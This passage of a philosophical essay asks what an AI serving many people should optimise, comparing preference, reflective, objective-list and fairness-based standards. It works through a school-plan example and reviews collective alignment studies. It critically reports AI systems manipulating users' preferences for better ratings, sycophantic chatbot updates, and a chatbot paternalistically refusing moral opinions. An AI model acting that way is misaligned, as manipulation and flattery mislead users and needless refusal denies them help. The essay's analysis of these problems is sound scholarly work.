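A system that maximises Bob's scores as they come in will accept the loss on the first day to gain more later, even if nobody designed it to manipulate him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. Real chatbot users can also end up in Bob's position. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. The study doesn't show that training had taught Claude to change people's minds to get better ratings.

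Using Bob's initial preferences protects him in this example only because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, showing him the material every day would score +300 by the same standard, even though he would lose interest if the system left him alone. A developer who learns a person's preferences once and then trains a system to satisfy them may keep those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man called Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

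A user's preferences at the end of an interaction are an unreliable standard, because the system can influence them. For example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well, so it supports her when she goes back to fast food. She ends up satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified by it at the start.

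A designer can't tell good influence from bad by looking at the rewards alone. The numbers in the table would be the same if the system were teaching a reluctant child to read. She scores the first lesson at −100 and, once she has begun to enjoy reading, every lesson at +100. Most people would approve of changing her preferences in this way, whereas in Bob's case it may seem obvious that his first state of mind should count and his second should not. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

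Sometimes the earlier preferences favour the change. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate his life as a poet. The assistant can defer to the earlier Derek and give him a life he will come to hate, or defer to the later one and deny him what he now wants most.

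A cautious designer might let the system influence a person only if that person would approve of the influence in every state of mind they could reach. This rule would stop the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but also from teaching the child to read. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. Doing nothing also has consequences, since it leaves Alice's friends and advertisers to shape her tastes. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

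Appealing to informed preferences would settle Bob's case if the conspiracy theories are false, but it may not settle Alice's. She might know every relevant fact about fast food at both times, but care more about her health at first and more about her pleasure later. What she would want on reflection would then depend on when she reflects, and if the assistant helps her reflect, it may influence which answer she reaches.

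An objective list has an advantage here because its standard stays the same when Alice's preferences change. If health is good for her, it doesn't stop being good for her when she stops caring about it. But the assistant still has to weigh her health against her enjoyment of food, and the list gives it no authority to refuse her order. Her original request might give it that authority, but only because she consented in advance.

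### What developers say they aim at

Developers do not train their models on approval alone. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers often also use examples generated from written statements of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI says its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the company still released a sycophantic update in April 2025. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when users in a trial like the model. This lets its staff overrule users' approval, so they need some view of what is good for users beyond what users like.

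OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT's default personality is designed to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. It adds that these qualities can have unintended side effects, and that no single default can suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. For example, one user may see a reply as supportive while another sees it as flattery.

Sharma and colleagues argue more firmly against imposing values on users. They think each person has to discover her own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her, even if the aim is to help her. They make an exception for users in an acute crisis, whose immediate safety they think should come first. The four researchers are giving their own position, not Anthropic's policy.

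Their approach can itself be paternalistic. When users asked for a moral verdict, the researchers could grade a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal or a suggestion that the user consult her own values. Someone who wants a second opinion, and knows it is only an opinion, could fairly object to a chatbot that keeps declining to give one. The researchers accept that deferring to someone else can be harmless, but a system that has access to only one conversation may be unable to tell when it is.

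Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) hold in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by Google DeepMind, that people's relationships with AI assistants should benefit them, preserve their autonomy and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". These aims can conflict. Talking to a chatbot every evening might make a lonely man feel better, but he might also gradually stop looking for other company. If he understands this and still prefers the chatbot, a theory of welfare based on informed preferences gives little reason to call his dependence unwarranted, while an objective list of goods that includes human friendship gives a strong reason to do so.

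## What should an AI serving many people optimise?

A developer who doesn't want to train a system on approval alone has to choose another target. Some researchers propose a better measure of what people want or of what is good for them. Others think the developer should first decide who gets to choose the measure.

### What people want, now or on reflection

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them mainly from what people do. If its actions affect many people, it should weigh all their preferences together. The best argument for this design is that a machine uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off.

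The main difficulty is that any behaviour fits many preferences, as Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. A family that keeps its children at home during the harvest may prefer short schooling, or it may want full schooling but need their labour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a more extreme result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. If someone pursues her goals competently, her behaviour also fits the hypothesis that she has the opposite goals and always does what is worst for them. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule this out. We reject the hypothesis because of what we already assume about people, and a machine needs similar assumptions to learn what anyone wants.

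Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that maximising everyone's combined preferences would be too complex to compute and would reward people for misreporting what they want.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition starts from what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly and for longer. An AI following this proposal would predict these wishes and act where they agree. This leaves room for moral progress without requiring the designers to foresee it. A machine built in 1700 to satisfy people's existing preferences might have helped preserve slavery, while one that correctly predicted what they would want on reflection might have helped end it.

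But improved wishes may still conflict. After long reflection, household 1 could still prefer short schooling and household 3 full schooling, which would leave the machine with no shared wish to act on. The proposal also has the same problems as informed preferences. Nobody can check the machine's predictions, and, as Gabriel notes, a well-informed person may still want to harm herself or others.

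### What is good for people

Gabriel also considers an AI that does what is objectively best for people. It would promote goods such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. He thinks people disagree less about these goods than about which aims are rational. Such an AI wouldn't help a user harm herself, and it would be less likely to harm other people on her behalf.

Gabriel doesn't think serving human interests is a sufficient target. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. A society might prevent a riot by punishing an innocent scapegoat, but that would still be wrong. The designer also needs a rule for trading one person's interests against another's. So Gabriel treats human interests mainly as a limit on acceptable AI, which should not harm them.

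London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, develop a version based on capabilities. They write what a person achieves as

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*),

where *x* is her resources, *s* is the state of her society, *c* is her own characteristics and *f* is the way she chooses to use what she has. The set of all the *b*'s within her reach is her freedom. A two-storey house, for example, provides safe shelter for someone with strong legs but not for someone who can no longer manage the stairs. An AI system counts as a resource in this model, so the same system can enlarge one person's freedom and do nothing for another's.

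This approach usefully distinguishes trivial help from help with something that matters. An assistant might satisfy a hundred small requests without advancing any plan the person cares about. However, London and Heidari do not intend anyone to turn their model into code that checks a system automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems for anyone who tries. The model gives designers a way to describe benefits and harms, but it does not give them a number to maximise.

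*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing. It criticises safety training for giving a system a "floor without ceiling", because the training specifies what the system must not do but not what excellent help would be. The paper points out that doctors promote health as well as prevent disease. One measure it suggests is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while building their skills to do it alone next time.

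Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism. They suggest that virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. When these goods occur together, a designer can avoid much of the philosophical debate. But they admit that the parts of a good life don't reliably occur together, and that when values are fundamentally opposed, the designer has to choose between them.

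Their main safeguard is consent. Clara, who is content in her garden centre, could choose an assistant that simply follows her instructions, or one that encourages her to use her gift for languages. This is a good answer for Clara, but it doesn't help three households that must share one school plan and want different things from it.

### Agreed norms, fair claims and richer models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. A tutor and a general assistant would have different standards, and neither would have to maximise humanity's preferences. The best argument for this is that people can agree about a role while disagreeing about how to live. A Catholic and an atheist may both think that a tutor should not do a child's homework.

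People are likely to disagree where the stakes are highest. The three households might all accept that the AI should be honest, hear from everyone and take no bribes, but still disagree on a plan. A designer could instead ask what reasonable people would agree to, but then she has to decide who is reasonable.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that alignment means treating people's claims fairly. On their view, an AI's principles should come from a fair process and be justifiable to the people they affect. This gives weight to household 3's complaint that under plan A it would lose so that others could gain.

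Several processes seem fair, but they lead to different results. A majority vote would select plan A, while a choice behind a veil of ignorance, another process Gabriel considers, might select plan C. A designer who can choose the process may therefore be able to determine which plan is selected.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what gets lost when institutions measure what people care about. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the platform records this as engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Aligning the AI with the company's goals would make things worse. Written principles are of limited help, because an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

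Edelman and colleagues therefore want "thick" models that record why something matters to a person and how her values fit together. Their main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and others developed, called moral graph elicitation. It has three steps:

1. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response.
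2. Participants compare the resulting values and judge whether someone becomes wiser in this situation by moving from one to another.
3. An algorithm uses these judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest.

Some participants first wanted to quote the Bible at the girl, but on reflection said they would look for ways she could consult trusted people with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

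That is an impressive level of acceptance on such a divisive subject, but the interview might also have softened people's views. For someone who believes that scripture settles the matter, that belief may be the value itself, and a method designed to filter out slogans could filter it out too. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical. Even a good record of what people value would not determine how much of one household's welfare to trade for another's.

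### A floor with preferences above it

Gabriel suggests that principles could combine some direction by the user with objective constraints. London and Heidari similarly hold that everyone has a right to a basic minimum, and that people may set their own priorities above it. In such a mixed design, every option must meet a minimum standard, and preferences determine the choice among those that do.

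If only the development scores counted, the choice of aggregation rule would make no difference in the school example. Full schooling (C) has the highest total (21, against 15 for B and 10 for A), the highest product (336, against 125 and 36) and the highest minimum (6, against 5 and 3), because every household's children develop more under C than under B, and more under B than under A.

Now suppose the AI rejects any plan that leaves a household below a minimum development score, then ranks the remaining plans by their preference scores.

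| Floor | Plans that reach it | Largest preference sum | Largest preference product | Highest preference minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A | B | C |
| 5 | B, C | B | B | C |
| 6 | C | C | C | C |
| 7 | None | – | – | – |

With a floor of 3, every plan qualifies and the AI chooses as it would without a standard. With a floor of 5, it rejects A, and B beats C by a preference total of 17 to 15. With a floor of 6, only C qualifies, so the households' preferences have no effect. A company could truthfully describe all three systems as respecting people's preferences above a basic minimum, so that description is not very informative unless the company also says how high the minimum is.

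A floor of 7 rules out every plan, so the designer also needs a rule for when no plan meets the floor. Choosing the plan with the smallest total shortfall would again give C, and preferences would again have no effect.

Adding the two kinds of score together would avoid a sharp cut-off, but the designer would need an exchange rate between them. A has the highest total if a point of development is worth less than about 0.36 points of preference, and C does if it is worth more. B doesn't have the highest total at any exchange rate, although a floor of 5 selects it. A floor is useful when nobody knows how to set an exchange rate, because it doesn't need one. It also can't produce the cycles that other ways of mixing a standard with preferences can, because whether a plan reaches the floor doesn't depend on which plan the AI compares it with.

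The drawback of a floor is that tiny differences near it can have large effects. If the AI has overestimated household 3's development under B by a tenth of a point, the true score is 4.9 and B fails. Households 1 and 2 then lose 3 points of preference between them, while household 3 gains 1. A floor of 5 would also exclude A even if all three households preferred it, so the mixed design can still violate the Pareto principle.

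The height of the floor could be based on human dignity or human rights law. Ratti and Graves explain that Nussbaum bases her minimum on dignity, and protects freedoms so central that a life without them would not be worthy of a human being. That supports a floor high enough to include reading, but probably not one that requires as much schooling as possible. Gabriel notes that human rights law already recognises a right to basic goods such as nutrition, health care and education, and that people in many cultures accept human rights for different reasons. But duties to provide such goods have less support than duties not to harm people. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights makes elementary education compulsory, which still leaves most of the dispute between the households open.

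A designer also has to decide what the floor applies to. London and Heidari want a floor for each sphere of life, because they deny that all aspects of a life can be measured on one scale. With a single development index, a plan that taught excellent arithmetic but hardly any reading might still reach 5. Separate floors would prevent that, but each new floor removes some options, so preferences have less influence on the choice.

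### Acting without knowing which theory is true

A designer may be unsure whether welfare consists in getting what one prefers or in something closer to development. One response is to give each theory a probability and choose the plan with the highest expected welfare, as she would if she were unsure of the facts.

Suppose she adds up the households' scores and gives the development theory a probability of 20 per cent. Plan A then scores 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 10 = 17.2, B scores 16.6 and C scores 16.2. If she raises the probability to 40 per cent, A falls to 15.4 and B to 16.2, while C rises to 17.4. The best plan changes from A to C at about 27 per cent.

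These sums treat one point of development as equal to one point of preference, which nothing in the example justifies. If the index's scale had twice as many points, C would win once the development theory's probability passed 15 per cent. Comparing two people's welfare raises a similar problem, but there we can look for evidence of how much each person has at stake. It is unclear what evidence could show that full schooling would matter more if one theory were true than short schooling would if the other were.

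The designer could rescale the totals so that the best plan under each theory scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The change from A to C then comes at 50 per cent. But adding a fourth plan, no schooling at all, with a development total of 0 and a preference total of 15, moves the change to about 66 per cent, even though it is not the best plan under either theory. The change moves because the gap between A and C now covers only about half of the development scale. Scaling people's preferences from 0 to 1 had the same fault.

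The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. One simple version measures each plan's gain over the worst plan under each theory, then multiplies the gains to get the Nash product. Plan B gains 2 under the preference theory (17 − 15) and 5 under the development theory (15 − 10), for a product of 10. A and C are each the worst plan under one theory, so their products are zero and B wins, provided the AI must pick a single plan and can't use a lottery. This method needs no common unit. But B would win even if the designer weighted the theories by probability and thought one of them had only a 1 per cent chance of being true, which gives a very unlikely theory far too much power.

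Uncertainty about what welfare is may be a better argument for a low floor than for any precise weighting. Someone who doubts that development matters in itself can still be confident that a child who never learns to read will probably be worse off, whether welfare is pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of goods. Whether a child who reads well should stay at school for another two years depends much more on which theory is right.

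Assigning probabilities does not settle who should decide. Gabriel points out that anyone who uses this method still has to convince others who reasonably assign different probabilities. The parents in household 1 might give the development theory 5 per cent, and would have no obvious reason to accept the designer's 40.

### Who may set the standard

Gabriel concludes that the central task is to find fair principles for AI, not to discover the true moral theory. He extends Rawls's worry about the state to AI, arguing that building even a true theory into a powerful system would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. This is a strong argument against letting a company's philosophers decide alone. But the truth about welfare still matters, because people taking part in a fair process need some idea of what is good for them.

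Existing codes of AI ethics offer little help in deciding what an AI should optimise. Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and others, which found that 84 such documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles required. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

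Anthropic tried asking the public what principles an AI should follow. Its usual method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) took the principles from about 1,000 Americans, who suggested rules for an AI and voted on each other's suggestions. The researchers used the votes to select rules, then grouped them by hand. Four of the researchers rewrote the rules as a constitution, and the team trained a model on it.

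In the *Collective Constitutional AI* tests, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions, and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively where the baseline might refuse to answer. So taking principles from the public need not make a model less capable. The results don't show that the model did what the participants wanted. *C3AI* (2025) observes that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. Edelman and colleagues doubt that anyone could meaningfully apply one of the public's principles, that the AI should be fun.

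*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is also a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose govern everybody. This may not matter much for many questions about a chatbot's manners. It would matter more in a vote on the floor for schooling, because households 1 and 2 could outvote household 3 and set the floor low enough to allow short schooling.

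OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to judge responses instead of proposing rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of whom could read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

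The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it seems. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model that did the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it did not ask the participants whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant.

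A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), gives the reasons behind people's rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They also made a shorter version, usually with four compatible criteria per prompt. When they tested new responses, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

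To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rated by one person. Only the participant who added a criterion rated it, whereas many people rated the criteria the researchers supplied, so the formula favours the researchers' criteria. The shorter version has a different bias, since it keeps the highest-rated criteria and often reflects the dominant views among participants. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of combining the data would give different scores, and they released the data so that people could try them.

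Participants in these studies advised OpenAI, which made the final decisions. Its staff adopted some of the changes the survey suggested, postponed others and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists tailored political content and erotica for adults as the two public preferences that OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but "control" seems too strong a word when the company can reject the results.

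The company did have a reason to review what people said. A participant who sees one request for a persuasive political message may be right that it is harmless, but she can't tell from a single conversation what would happen if millions of people used the same system to produce messages aimed at individual voters.

### One assistant or one policy

If each household could have its own school plan, the AI wouldn't need to add, multiply or compare anyone's scores. Households 1 and 2 would choose A and household 3 would choose C, for a preference total of 23, compared with 19 under the best single plan. With a floor of 5, households 1 and 2 would choose B and household 3 would still choose C, for a total of 18, compared with 17 if everyone had B. Separate plans remove the conflict between households, but they don't settle how high the floor should be, because the children still depend on what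 their parents choose.

A personal assistant for an adult is the easiest case for following preferences. The user can ignore its advice, change its settings or stop using it, and most of the consequences are often hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still hold it to the standard of a good assistant, which doesn't mean granting every wish. Laukkonen and colleagues would let the user authorise the assistant to remind her of her longer-term goals. Either way, the objective standard of welfare can stay low without neglecting people who have no say in what the assistant does.

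People can't individually opt out of a system that allocates school places or donor hearts. Some of those it affects are children, and whatever it gives one person leaves less for others. It therefore needs an explicit rule for combining people's claims, and a guaranteed minimum level of welfare may be the only protection for someone when other people's preferences outweigh theirs.

Many personal assistants, each serving one household, can also together have the effect of a policy. Suppose that the secondary school can stay open only if at least two of the three households keep their children in it, and that each household's assistant helps it get the plan it prefers. Households 1 and 2 take their children out early, and the school closes. Household 3 is left with short schooling, which it scores at 1. Together, the three assistants have imposed plan A on everyone, although nobody asked any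 of them to choose a plan for the district.
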